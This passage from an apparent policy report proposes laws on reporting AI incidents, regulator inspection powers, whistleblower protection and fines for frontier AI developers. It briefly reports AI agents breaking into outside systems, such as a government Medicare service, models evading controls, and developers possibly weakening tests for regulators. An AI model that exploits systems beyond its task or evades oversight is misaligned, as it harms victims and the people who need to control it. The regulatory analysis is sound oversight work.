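| Illinois, from January 2027 | 72 hours or 15 days | 15 or 27 August | Almost certainly not |
| Code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 14 August | No sign of such disruption |
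| Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August | Possibly |
| Code, death | 10 days | 22 August | No |
| Code, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 27 August | Probably not |

Fischer and Presta give the Illinois deadline as 72 hours, while other published accounts give the same limits as in California. Anyone who wants to borrow the Illinois rule should take it from the act itself.

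OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, so it would have missed every deadline in the table, California's by 14 days and New York's by 26. But only the Code's five-day rule might realistically have applied, and even that is doubtful, because the model was unreleased and the victim was outside the EU. Reports under the Code go to the AI Office in confidence, so Australia might not have learned of the incident even if OpenAI had fully complied with European rules.

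The Code gives a developer five days to report a cyber breach but ten to report a death. The difference makes some sense, because a break-in can spread while the company investigates, and finding out whether a model contributed to a death may take time. But a model that has contributed to one death may soon contribute to another. Deadlines should therefore depend on whether the danger continues as well as on the type of harm.

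The rules need only two deadlines: 24 hours if life is in danger or the developer has not yet stopped the model, and 72 hours for any other reportable incident. Australian businesses must already report ransomware payments within 72 hours under the legislation described in the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25*. Fifteen days is too long when the victim has an open security hole and does not know about it.

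A 72-hour limit means some first reports will be wrong. Services Australia needed until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability OpenAI had described, and it called in security testers to help. Ten mistaken reports would waste a lot of this kind of work. But OpenAI's notice was a short email, and it is hard to see why the company needed 29 days to send it.

### Who should receive the report

OpenAI's email went to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. It arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, and staff found it on Friday afternoon during a daily check of the inbox. They began to validate it on Monday. The news reached the Prime Minister's office, the country's AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator nine days after the email arrived.

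The government caused some of this delay. PM&C found that the official procedures worked for malicious cyber activity but did not suit a new kind of incident, and that agencies were slow to recognise its wider importance. The agency's security staff read the message as a routine tip about a software flaw. A tighter deadline for OpenAI would not have helped them see that an AI agent had already used the flaw.

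The statute should name one office to receive reports and require it to have someone on duty at all hours, because deadlines can fall on weekends. A 72-hour deadline that started on 12 August, for example, would have ended on a Saturday. The office should have 24 hours to inform the security agencies and any other interested regulator. The developer should also contact the victim directly, since the victim is the one who can fix the vulnerability.

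In California, developers send the 15-day report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but can send the 24-hour warning to any suitable authority, such as the police. This makes sense because in an emergency the developer should contact whoever can act fastest. But the law should also require a copy of the warning to go to the office that receives the 15-day reports. Otherwise, that office may never learn of the most dangerous cases.

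Developers should report incidents to every country where the model affected people or computer systems. A government can't count on the developer's home country to pass the reports on. In October 2026, a White House task force said that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for reporting them to the federal government, according to Hoefer. That process may give the US government a good picture of incidents at American companies, but it will not by itself inform the governments of Australia or Kenya. Developers are likely to accept one standard form for all countries because it saves them work when their engineers are busiest.

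### What the report should contain

The first notice should be short enough to write in an hour. It needs to identify the model, the systems it reached, when it did so, whether it has stopped, and an engineer who can answer questions. The developer should separate what it knows from what it suspects.

Later reports can follow the Code, which requires signatories to describe the chain of events and its root cause, any related patterns in their monitoring data, and what they have done or recommend doing about the problem. They must send interim reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The developer has much influence over when an incident counts as resolved, so a national law should also require a full report after six months, even if work on the incident continues.

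GovAI also proposes that developers have to preserve specified data and that it be possible to tell reliably whose agent did what. In the RubyGems case, outside researchers and OpenAI disagree about whether agents tried to exploit a flaw. If the researchers are right, the event was at least a near miss under the definition suggested above. If OpenAI is right, it may not have been reportable. An official can't decide between them without complete logs. A simple rule would require the developer to give each agent an identifier, record it with every outside connection, and supply the matching records when a victim asks whether an agent was theirs.

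### Who should investigate

The developer has to begin the investigation, because it has the logs and the staff who understand the model. But it also has a conflict of interest, because it may prefer to blame a badly configured test, which it can fix in a day, rather than a tendency in the model that would delay the next release.

The Hugging Face case shows that outside investigators can produce useful findings quickly. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, published the results of its investigation on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach. GovAI said the investigations identified concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. OpenAI took part voluntarily, and the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent investigation, so GovAI recommends making one compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near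 misses.

The word "sufficiently" needs a definition, because too few people can do this work to investigate every incident. The law might require an independent investigation when a model acting without instructions enters someone else's system, when an incident may involve a death, or when the victim and the developer disagree about the facts. The regulator could decide case by case for less serious events.

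Australia already has a possible home for such investigations. A 2024 cyber security law set up a Cyber Incident Review Board to review some incidents afterwards. The government modelled the board partly on the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which investigates crashes, according to Mallesons' *Cyber security if you share an incident report with the government*. Such investigators try to find out why something happened and leave punishment to others, so people have less reason to hide things from them. But a board can spend a year on a careful report while the developer releases three more models, so it should have to publish urgent safety advice as soon as it has any.

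A country with only a few specialists can ask to join another government's investigation. Its law should let the regulator accept the result and also question the developer itself about the effects on local people and systems.

### What to publish

Victims need to know about an incident quickly, and other developers need to know before they make the same mistake. The general public can wait a little longer. According to Fischer and Presta, Google took nearly two months to tell the public about Gemini's break-ins, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

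California's law provides for an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. This protects companies but is little use to an engineer who wants to know which type of barrier failed. A national regulator could publish a one-page notice of each serious incident within 30 days, naming the developer and the model and describing the failure in general terms. The notice should leave out any detail that would help someone repeat the attack, and the victim's name if the victim asks. The regulator should delay publication while the security hole is still open.

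Other developers should get a fuller confidential version immediately. GovAI also wants developers to plan how they will fix the failures, and regulators to check that developers follow those plans. Publishing the developer's promised deadline for a fix, and later whether the developer met it, would put some pressure on companies and take almost no effort.

### Protecting companies that report early

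A company that reports an incident gives the government evidence against itself, so its lawyers will usually advise it to say as little and as late as possible. Suppose reporting costs the company $1 million in legal fees and penalties, and one in ten hidden incidents is discovered. Concealment then looks cheaper unless discovery costs the company more than $10 million. A legislature can make concealment more expensive, make reporting cheaper, or do both.

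Australia's cyber law makes reporting less risky for businesses through a "limited use" rule, which restricts how officials may share what a business voluntarily tells the National Cyber Security Coordinator. The law has separate sections on secondary use, legal privilege and admissibility as evidence (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024). Recommendation 4 is to give AI developers similar protection.

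Drafters can't simply extend the existing rule, for two reasons. The section on admissibility refers to information from an "impacted entity", which in the Medicare case was Services Australia. OpenAI was the company whose agent did the damage, so the section probably would not have protected its email. The rule also covers *voluntary* information, while Recommendation 3 might make reporting compulsory. A new clause has to cover compulsory reports expressly:

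> (1) If a developer reports an incident on time, nobody may use the contents of the report as evidence against the developer, or against the employees who prepared it, in proceedings about the incident. (2) This protection does not apply to proceedings for a false, incomplete or late report. (3) This protection does not prevent anyone from using evidence that they obtained in another way.

Victims could reasonably object to this protection, because they may want to sue and the report could be their best evidence. Subsection (3) preserves much of their case by keeping the logs and the engineers' testimony available to a court. A legislature that finds the protection too generous to developers could limit it to penalties and let victims use the report in compensation claims, but developers would then write more guarded reports.

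In Australia and the United States, a person can often refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, but a company can't. An engineer who fears prosecution may therefore decline to explain what happened, and that fear would grow if Australia created the criminal offence that the same review raised. This is why subsection (1) names the employees as well as the company.

GovAI proposes piloting such protection before making it permanent, which is sensible because nobody knows how far it would change companies' behaviour. A regulator could offer it for two years and compare companies' reports with what researchers and victims discover independently. If outsiders kept finding serious incidents that no company had reported, the protection would have failed to encourage early reporting, and the legislature would have to rely more on penalties. The time limit in the clause matters as much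 as the protection. Under a 72-hour rule, OpenAI would have lost the protection on 15 August, 26 days before it wrote to Services Australia.

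## Giving the regulator powers to obtain information and inspect

Under a reporting duty, a regulator learns only about the incidents that a developer notices and chooses to disclose. To find the rest, its officials must be able to demand documents, question staff and test models themselves. The table lists these powers from mildest to strongest.

| Power | Breach it can reveal | Safeguard it needs |
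|---|---|---|
| Registration | A developer offers a covered model without filing anything | A short form, with emergency contacts left off the public list |
| Record-keeping | Test results are missing or altered | Limits on how long companies keep users' data |
| Information requests | The developer broke its own framework or left out a bad result | Written reasons, a realistic deadline and a right to appeal |
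| Interviews | Managers pressed staff to pass a model | A lawyer in the room, and a ban on using the answers against the employee |
| Tests through the public interface | Safeguards are weaker than the developer reported | Strict handling of any dangerous output |
| Access to internal systems, code or weights | The model on sale is not the one the developer tested | Work on the developer's premises, without copies |
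| Entry to premises | Someone is hiding or destroying records | A judge's warrant for a stated purpose |

A developer has more reason to answer information requests fully if it knows that officials could search its offices, even if they never do.

Interviews give the regulator information that nobody wrote down. For example, a Model Report might correctly state that evaluators had 20 business days with a model, but an evaluator could tell the regulator that the model kept crashing for 15 of those days.

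Tests through the public interface are cheap, but a developer could apply stricter filters to an account in the regulator's name than to other accounts. Volkswagen did something similar when it fitted cars with software that cut emissions during laboratory tests. The regulator should therefore repeat some tests through accounts opened under other names. The statute has to authorise this, because developers' terms of service usually forbid attempts to defeat safeguards.

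An official with internal access can compare the hash of the weights the developer tested with the hash of the weights now running on its servers. If the hashes differ, the developer must account for every change, though a mismatch doesn't prove a breach because developers update models often.

Entry is the hardest power to use against a foreign developer, because one country's officials can't search an office in another without that country's consent. A Kenyan warrant would cover the developer's local representative and any data centre in Kenya, but not its headquarters in San Francisco. The European Commission could inspect the online marketplace Temu without warning in December 2025 because it did so in Ireland, under the EU's law on foreign subsidies. Even then, Sorainen (2026) reported the Commission's preliminary view that Temu had not complied with several requests for documents. A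 small country can require developers to agree, when they register, to admit its inspectors at headquarters, and could then treat a refusal as a breach.

### The EU's four steps

Articles 90 to 93 of the AI Act set out how the Commission can act against the developer of a frontier model:

1. **Expert alert.** A panel of independent scientists can warn the AI Office that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level.
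2. **Request for documents.** The Commission can demand the documentation that the Act requires, and any other information it needs to assess compliance.
3. **Evaluation.** The AI Office can test the model or have independent experts do so.
4. **Requested measures.** The Commission can ask the developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The panel has 60 members, who serve two-year terms and sign declarations of confidentiality, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission had planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before its full powers began. An alert is useful because it comes from people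 who don't work for the developer or the regulator, but the Commission can request documents without waiting for one.

The AI Office has less freedom over evaluations. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may test a model to check compliance only if the information it has requested is insufficient. A developer under suspicion could send many more documents and argue that they are sufficient. This condition does not apply when the office is investigating a systemic risk, though it must consult a board of member states in either case. A national law should let the regulator use its powers in any order.

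Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. A developer could contest this, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes research models and prototypes. The coverage rule suggested earlier would avoid the dispute because it includes a developer's unreleased models.

Detailed rules for evaluations took effect on 10 August 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces them. The Commission can ask for access to the model through a programming interface, or for access to source code, the weights or the computers that host the model. Evaluators can also inspect and change the model's internal state while they use it. They may get every level of access that the developer's employees have, and the developer may not impose technical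 limits that seriously hinder the evaluation.

One rule lets the Commission make a developer switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. This keeps the test questions secret from the developer. But a thief could also exploit unlogged access to the weights, and after a leak nobody could establish whether the evaluators were responsible. A safer national rule would keep the logs but encrypt them and give the only key to a court, which would release it after a suspected leak or a dispute about what the evaluators did.

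The rules on outside experts are worth copying. Before appointing an expert, the Commission considers whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It also checks at least the past twelve months for any contract between the expert and a developer. A developer can object to an expert in writing but can't choose the replacement.

If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. In ordinary cases it has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Much of the evidence may disappear before then, since even the retention periods suggested earlier would let a developer delete agents' commands after one year. The regulator therefore needs the power to order a developer to preserve records as soon as it suspects a breach, even if it doesn't yet know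 which ones it will want to read.

### The Commission's first requests

Published accounts differ on when the Commission first used these powers to request information. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) dates the requests to 1 September, possibly because Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) appeared that day. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, which is almost certainly right because Mätzler's firm represents developers in the EU.

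MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reported that more than 30 companies received requests. According to Euractiv, more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, but only some developers of the most advanced models received the security questions. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission wanted to know how these developers stop people or AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety advice, and how they monitor models after release.

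The Commission titled each of its AI requests "Simple request for information". In EU competition cases, which the law firm Orrick (2024) used as a guide to the Commission's AI powers, a company may leave a simple request unanswered but risks a fine if its answer is misleading. The AI requests seem to work similarly, since Euractiv reported that the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a second one and fine a company that ignores the second. A national regulator with few staff should make its first request binding so that it doesn't have to send another.

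Virkkunen said the Commission had not sent the security questions to some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. This is a weak reason to exempt them, because the Act penalises misleading answers to a formal request but not careless remarks in a meeting. Sending every covered developer the same basic questions also lets a regulator compare the answers and see who left something out.

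OpenAI and Anthropic had to answer formal requests for information about their models' break-ins. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates those requests to October. They may have been a second round, or the press may only then have learned who had received the first. According to Constantin, the Commission's questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of and whether the break-ins had affected any organisation in the EU.

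On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc noted that the Commission would confirm only that it was "currently assessing the replies". Almost fifteen weeks after the first requests, it had not announced a finding against anyone. People familiar with the case thought the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts doubted that the Act extends that far.

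A small country can benefit from this work with little effort. Its regulator could ask each developer for a copy of the answers it sent to the EU, and then ask only about what those answers leave out.

### What American officials can demand

New York can use its register to identify the simplest breach, a large developer operating in the state without filing. DIGIT, a new state office, will run the scheme and can act against companies that fail to register, although a spokesperson would not say how, according to Chip Dispatch. The state has also launched a research centre at SUNY Binghamton, with $55 million in donations and capital funding, to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. Unless the centre has a right to see internal records and unreleased models, it will be able to test only commercially available products.

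California's SB 53 relies on documents that developers publish or send in. The Carnegie report calls this approach "trust but verify", but the law does not expressly let officials test a model, question staff or enter premises. The attorney general can still subpoena documents under general state law. Illinois leaves most of the checking to private auditors, who start in 2028. Annual audits suit routine compliance, but an official who suspects a developer of faking a test should not have to wait for the next audit.

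US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. According to Mills, the board would evaluate AI risks and set enforceable standards. By early October, the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote on the bill. A rival House draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, which could leave New York unable to enforce its register.

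The US Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and testimony from an AI company without a frontier AI law. It has a general power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, which covers AI companies as it does most other businesses.

Most countries have a consumer protection agency with similar powers, which could start questioning developers before parliament passes a new law. If a developer advertises that it tests every model for dangerous abilities and it doesn't, it has made an ordinary false claim. But consumer law is a poor substitute for a frontier AI statute. A developer can't break safety claims it never made, and publishing a detailed framework gives investigators more to use against it. The harm from poorly protected weights might also fall on people who aren't the company's customers.

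### A clause that grants the powers

> (1) The regulator may require a developer, its representative or a company that hosts its models to preserve or produce any record relevant to this Act by a stated date. (2) The regulator may require anyone who works for the developer to answer questions. Nobody may use the answers to prosecute that person, except for lying in them. (3) The regulator may test any model offered in this country without notifying the developer, including through accounts in other names. (4) If the regulator gives written reasons, it may require access to an unreleased model, source code or model weights. The developer may choose a secure place for this work and may forbid copies. (5) With a judge's warrant, the regulator may enter premises in this country and seize records. (6) The regulator may use these powers in any order.

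Subsection (1) includes hosts because they may hold the only records of how customers used an open model. Subsection (4) requires reasons because access to weights is risky. It doesn't require proof of a breach, since officials often need that access to find one.

### Trade secrets, privilege and security

Developers will object that their test methods and model designs are trade secrets. The law usually lets officials see such secrets but restricts what they do with them. Under the EU's implementing rules, when one company's secrets become evidence against another, the accused company can see the full file only through named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not pass it on. Companies must also mark what they consider secret, and if they don't, the Commission may assume that nothing is. A national law should copy that rule to keep developers from marking every page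 confidential.

Legal privilege rightly protects communications between a client and a lawyer, but a developer could misuse it by having its lawyers commission every incident investigation and then claiming privilege over the findings. EU competition law limits this by denying privilege to communications with in-house lawyers. A national statute could instead exclude from privilege any record it requires, such as a log or test result. If the regulator and the developer disagree about a document, an independent lawyer could read it under seal and decide within ten days whether it is privileged.

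The most serious objection is about security, because an inspector with access to the weights is one more person a spy could bribe or impersonate. Officials can reduce this risk by working on the developer's machines and taking no copies, as security auditors would. The law should require the regulator to vet its inspectors and to notify the developer at once if it loses any material. If a developer still refuses access, it should have to propose another way for officials to learn the same facts.

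### Whistleblowers

A regulator can't ask for a document it doesn't know exists. An employee can tell officials about, for example, a test that a manager ordered staff to repeat until the model passed, but may lose a highly paid job for doing so.

Kodama and Chen set out who has protection in California and the EU.

| Law | Who is protected | What they may disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees in California who assess or manage risks | A specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The attorney general, federal authorities, a supervisor, or a colleague who can investigate |
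| California's general labour law | Any employee in California | A breach of any state or federal law | A government agency, a supervisor, or a colleague who can investigate |
| EU Code of Practice | Anyone who does work for a signatory | Systemic risks from its models | Competent authorities |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees with contracts under EU law | Breaches of the AI Act | The AI Office's online tool, among others |

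California's SB 53 gives special protection to employees who work on risk, which helps most when a danger breaks no law. In that case, a software engineer who notices that a model keeps evading its controls is less protected than a colleague on the risk team. SB 53 also forbids contracts that stop covered employees from disclosing such dangers. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Reporting internally can get problems fixed quickly, but employees should not have to do so before going outside the company, since it may alert the people they are reporting.

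California's provisions do not cover contractors, and the EU directive does not protect an engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract. The Code covers more people, but it is voluntary. CSIS compared nine texts and found whistleblower protection in all except New York's law and the Seoul commitments. A New York employee may still have some protection under general labour law.

None of these laws clearly protects someone in California who contacts a regulator in Australia or Kenya. SB 53's list of recipients includes no foreign authority. American trade secret law gives immunity to people who confidentially report a suspected crime to federal, state or local officials, but does not mention foreign ones. A national law can't change this, but it can penalise the developer for retaliating:

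> (1) Anyone who works or has worked for a developer, including as a contractor or independent evaluator, may give the regulator information that they reasonably believe shows a breach of this Act or a serious danger from a model. (2) No contract may prevent this. (3) A developer that dismisses, threatens, sues or otherwise punishes a person for such a disclosure breaches this Act, wherever the punishment takes place. (4) The regulator must not reveal the person's identity without their consent, unless a court orders it to.

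A Kenyan court could not give an engineer in San Francisco their job back, but under subsection (3) the regulator could act against the developer's business in Kenya. Officials should also advise people abroad to see a lawyer first, and to describe a document instead of copying it, since the regulator can then demand it. If only four people knew about a faked test, a request for that test alone would expose the source, so officials should ask for every test from the same quarter.

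Business customers are another source of evidence, because they notice when a model changes without warning. Under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), companies that build on a model can complain that its developer has broken Articles 53 to 55. Other people and businesses can use a separate complaint tool. A small country could put all of these channels on one web page if it assigns someone to read the submissions.

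### Staff, money and secure rooms

The AI Office is probably the largest regulator of its kind, but it is still small. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* lists about as many people working on AI safety as the 38 that Soares counted after enforcement began. The EU's cybersecurity agency also helps. Christoph cited a report by the research group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the present safety team.

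A country that asks for existing documents needs far fewer staff. It might manage with a dozen people who can read a Model Report critically, run some tests, handle incidents and take a company to court. Staffing one desk around the clock for incident reports takes five people working 35 hours each to cover the 168 hours in a week, before allowing for holidays or illness. The regulator should share that desk with the national cybersecurity centre.

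Pay is a harder problem, because developers can offer engineers several times a civil servant's salary. The statute can exempt technical posts from normal pay scales, and an annual fee from large developers can cover the extra cost. The law should set the fee by formula, so that companies can't bargain over the budget of the office that inspects them. Secondments from universities also help, but those from developers are riskier, and staff seconded from a developer shouldn't work on cases involving that company or its competitors.

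People already move easily between government and AI developers. Of those who worked on the Carnegie report about California's law, one has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, another joined Anthropic, and an adviser joined OpenAI. Such moves are natural in a small field and spread useful knowledge, but an inspector who hopes to work for a developer next year may be lenient with it now. A one-year ban on inspectors joining a company they have inspected is reasonable, though a five-year ban would probably deter the best applicants.

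Testing also needs computing power. A test consisting of 300 agent runs, each using 10 million tokens at $10 per million, would cost $30,000. A regulator that ran ten such tests on each of ten models would spend $3 million. Developers should therefore provide free computing for official tests, up to a limit in the statute. The regulator also needs a locked room with computers without a network connection for reading confidential files, but this costs much less.

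Several countries can share an inspection, with one team testing for cyberattack abilities, another for biological knowledge and a third for safeguards in local languages. The main obstacle is confidentiality law, which normally bars a regulator from showing a company's documents to a foreign regulator. The statute should allow such sharing with named partners that protect secrets equally well. Competition authorities already solve the same problem by asking companies for waivers, and most companies agree because they would rather answer the same questions only once. Each country should still reach its own decision on the shared evidence.

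### Advising and policing

Developers may tell a separate safety institute more than they would tell the regulator, but everyone who understands the models may then work at the institute, leaving the regulator with lawyers but no technical experts.

The AI Office both helps companies and investigates them. Mätzler found its approach before August 2026 "very cooperative", and it now has to investigate companies it spent a year helping. According to the European Commission, its lead scientific adviser is supposed to support innovation and adoption as well as model testing. A person with both tasks may find it awkward to recommend withdrawing a popular model.

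A country with enough specialists should separate the regulator from the institute and let the regulator commission tests from it. A small country can put both in one organisation with different heads, and keep any duty to promote the AI industry in another ministry. Advice should be in writing and should not bind the enforcement staff. Companies also need to know in advance what will happen to information they disclose when they ask for help. A fair rule would stop the regulator from using a request for advice as evidence of a breach, but let it demand the underlying records in the normal way. The rule should never apply to a reportable incident, because a developer could then describe a break-in as a request for advice and avoid the 72-hour deadline.

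## Setting penalties and other sanctions

Several of the laws described so far cap fines at or below a developer's sales for one hour, so a regulator gains little by proving a breach under them.

### The maximum fines

The table applies each maximum penalty to a developer with $60 billion in annual revenue. The row for the Schatz-Warner bill, the US Senate proposal for an AI Safety Board, is based on one incident report filed 26 days late, which is how late OpenAI's notice of the Medicare break-in would have been under New York's 72-hour rule.

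| Law | Maximum fine | For this developer | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.8 billion | 11 days |
| Schatz-Warner bill | $250,000 per violation per day | $6.5 million | 57 minutes |
| New York | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million (0.005% of revenue) | 26 minutes |
| California | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 9 minutes |
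| South Korea | 30 million won | About $20,000 | 10 seconds |

Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer if it shows that the developer intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, gave misleading answers, refused access for an evaluation or ignored a requested measure. A small regulator should have the same powers, because it can often prove obstruction more easily than poor testing.

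The clause that Kodama and Chen quote bases California's penalty on the severity of the violation. The New York figures come from Chip Dispatch, and the Senate bill figures come from Mills. California, New York and Illinois all apply their civil penalties only to large developers.

South Korea's fine is low, and it applies only if a company fails to tell users they are dealing with AI, fails to appoint a local representative, or ignores an order to correct a violation. The ministry therefore can't fine a developer for skipping a risk assessment unless the developer also ignores an order to do one.

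A fine set as a share of turnover grows with the company, but its size depends on whose turnover counts. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act* reads the Act's 3% as a share of the whole group's turnover. A national law should specify group turnover, because a laboratory may be a small subsidiary of a very large company. For a laboratory with no revenue, the maximum fine in the EU would be only €15 million.

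### When a fine deters

A company that weighs costs against benefits will be deterred only if

chance of paying × fine > gain from the breach.

Suppose a developer could skip four weeks of testing for a model that will earn $650 million in profit a year. Releasing it four weeks early is worth $50 million. If regulators catch one such breach in five, the fine must exceed $250 million ($50 million ÷ 0.2) to make skipping the tests unprofitable on average.

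Only the EU's maximum penalty is high enough for this developer. California would have to prove more than 250 violations and impose the full penalty for each. Under the Schatz-Warner bill, a single violation would have to last more than 1,000 days.

The "one in five" has to be the share of breaches that end in a paid fine. If officials notice half of all breaches, prove four-fifths of those and collect half of the fines, the developer pays for only one breach in five. Delay weakens the fine further. To a company that discounts future costs at 10% a year, $250 million due in five years is equivalent to about $155 million today.

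Even the EU's maximum fine might not deter this breach, because fines must be proportionate and a first offender is unlikely to get the maximum. If the usual fine were a tenth of that, or $180 million, the Commission would have to catch at least 28% of breaches to deter them.

Other breaches need much smaller fines. A developer that doesn't register saves a few days of staff time, and anyone can see that its name is missing from the public list, so a $1 million cap is enough. That cap is far too low for a hidden breach that lets a developer launch earlier.

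Regulators can also deter breaches by catching more of them. If officials caught two in five, the necessary fine would fall to $125 million. A small country should probably try to improve detection first, since it can hire inspectors more easily than it can collect $250 million from a foreign company.

Australia has not yet chosen its figure. The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) reports that Olivia Shen, an expert on national security and AI, suggested the government could use its planned digital duty of care for social media companies as a benchmark. That law would allow fines of up to A$109.2 million, less than half of what the example requires. Shen thought a lower figure would look too lenient, while a much higher one might discourage investment. The article also notes that technology companies have absorbed fines of around $2 billion in Europe. Those fines may still have worked,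 because a fine can remove the profit from a breach without threatening the company's survival.

### What counts as one violation

A cap on penalties "per violation" doesn't set the maximum total penalty unless the law also defines what counts as one violation. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to run four tests on every model, then skips all four for three models. A court could count one failure to follow the framework, three improper releases or twelve missed tests. Under California's cap of $1 million per violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 million, $3 million or $12 million.

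Late reporting raises a similar problem. California penalises a large developer that "fails to report an incident as required", which appears to count as one violation however late the report is. The penalty would then give a developer that has missed the deadline no further reason to hurry. A daily fine would, but the law needs to make clear whether the daily cap applies to each violation separately. Mills describes the Senate bill's cap once as $250,000 "per violation, per day" and once as $250,000 per day. For three violations lasting 26 days, the first version allows $19.5 million and the second $6.5 million.

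New York's higher cap for later violations could apply to every violation after the first, or only to those that follow a first penalty. If a developer commits ten breaches before the state notices any of them, the maximum would be $28 million on the first reading (one breach at $1 million and nine at $3 million) and $10 million on the second.

The EU avoids most of these disputes by capping the fine as a share of turnover and having the Commission consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. Article 101 also mentions a "periodic penalty payment", a fine that grows until the company complies, but does not give the Commission power to impose one. A country that copies the article should add that power.

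A national clause could treat late paperwork separately from more profitable breaches:

> (1) The maximum penalty for a late or missing filing, other than an incident report, is $1 million. (2) The maximum penalty for any other breach is the highest of (a) $15 million, (b) 3% of the worldwide revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the previous financial year, and (c) five times what the developer gained or saved through the breach. (3) A developer commits a separate breach for each duty it breaks in relation to each model. (4) For each day that a breach continues after the regulator gives notice of it, the developer is liable to a further penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue. (5) The total penalty for breaches arising from the same events must be proportionate to their combined seriousness.

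Paragraph (2)(c) covers the laboratory with no revenue, and its multiple of five matches a one-in-five chance of having to pay. The developer and the regulator will argue about the size of the gain, but the developer's launch plans and sales forecasts should be good evidence. The daily penalty in subsection (4) would be up to $1.6 million for the developer in the table.

### Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw a model

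Unlike a fine, which punishes a developer after the breach, an order such as a suspension can stop the danger. Suspension also reduces the developer's gain, because a model released four weeks early earns nothing extra if the regulator then suspends it for four weeks.

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which concern documentation and representatives, but not with Article 55, which contains the duties to evaluate, secure and report. To address problems under Article 55, the Commission can request risk mitigation if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer for breaking Article 55. But it has no express power to request the simplest remedy, which is for the developer to finish the missing test. A national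 law should let the regulator order compliance with every duty.

The word "request" is also too weak. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine, but it can keep selling the model while the case continues. The EU's procedural rules, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), partly solve this by allowing urgent interim measures, but only when there is both an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage. The Commission could therefore struggle to use them against a developer that did every required test and then discovered an unexpected dangerous ability.

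> (1) The regulator may order a developer to correct a breach by a stated date, switch off a function, stop accepting new customers, or stop offering a model in this country. (2) If a model poses an immediate risk of serious harm, the regulator may make such an order without finding a breach. That order lapses after 30 days unless a court extends it. (3) An appeal does not suspend an order unless the court decides otherwise.

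The orders in subsection (1) range from mild to severe because withdrawal also hurts customers. A hospital that has built its appointment system on a model can't replace it overnight. Stopping new sales puts pressure on the developer without affecting that hospital. Switching off one function may remove the danger. Full withdrawal makes sense when the danger affects the whole model or the developer has ignored a milder order.

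Sometimes a developer will offer to fix the problem. Under Article 93, the Commission can make such commitments binding and close the case without a fine, and it can reopen the case if the developer breaks them. This can improve safety much sooner than a long dispute. But if officials always settle, a developer can breach the law, wait to be caught and then promise to do what it should have done already. A settlement should therefore at least require the developer to give up what it gained from the breach.

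### Public contracts, publicity and managers

A government can penalise a developer by excluding it from public contracts, which avoids having to collect a fine. The exclusion should cover purchases through resellers, or the developer will use them to keep selling to the government. The government should reserve exclusion for serious breaches, such as lying to the regulator, and end it after perhaps two years if the developer has corrected the problem. Ministries that already use the developer's models will need time to change supplier.

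Publishing the regulator's findings costs almost nothing. Business customers can use them when choosing a supplier, and regulators abroad can ask about the same model. The regulator should publish only after reaching a decision, because early allegations are sometimes wrong. It should give the developer's reply the same prominence as the findings.

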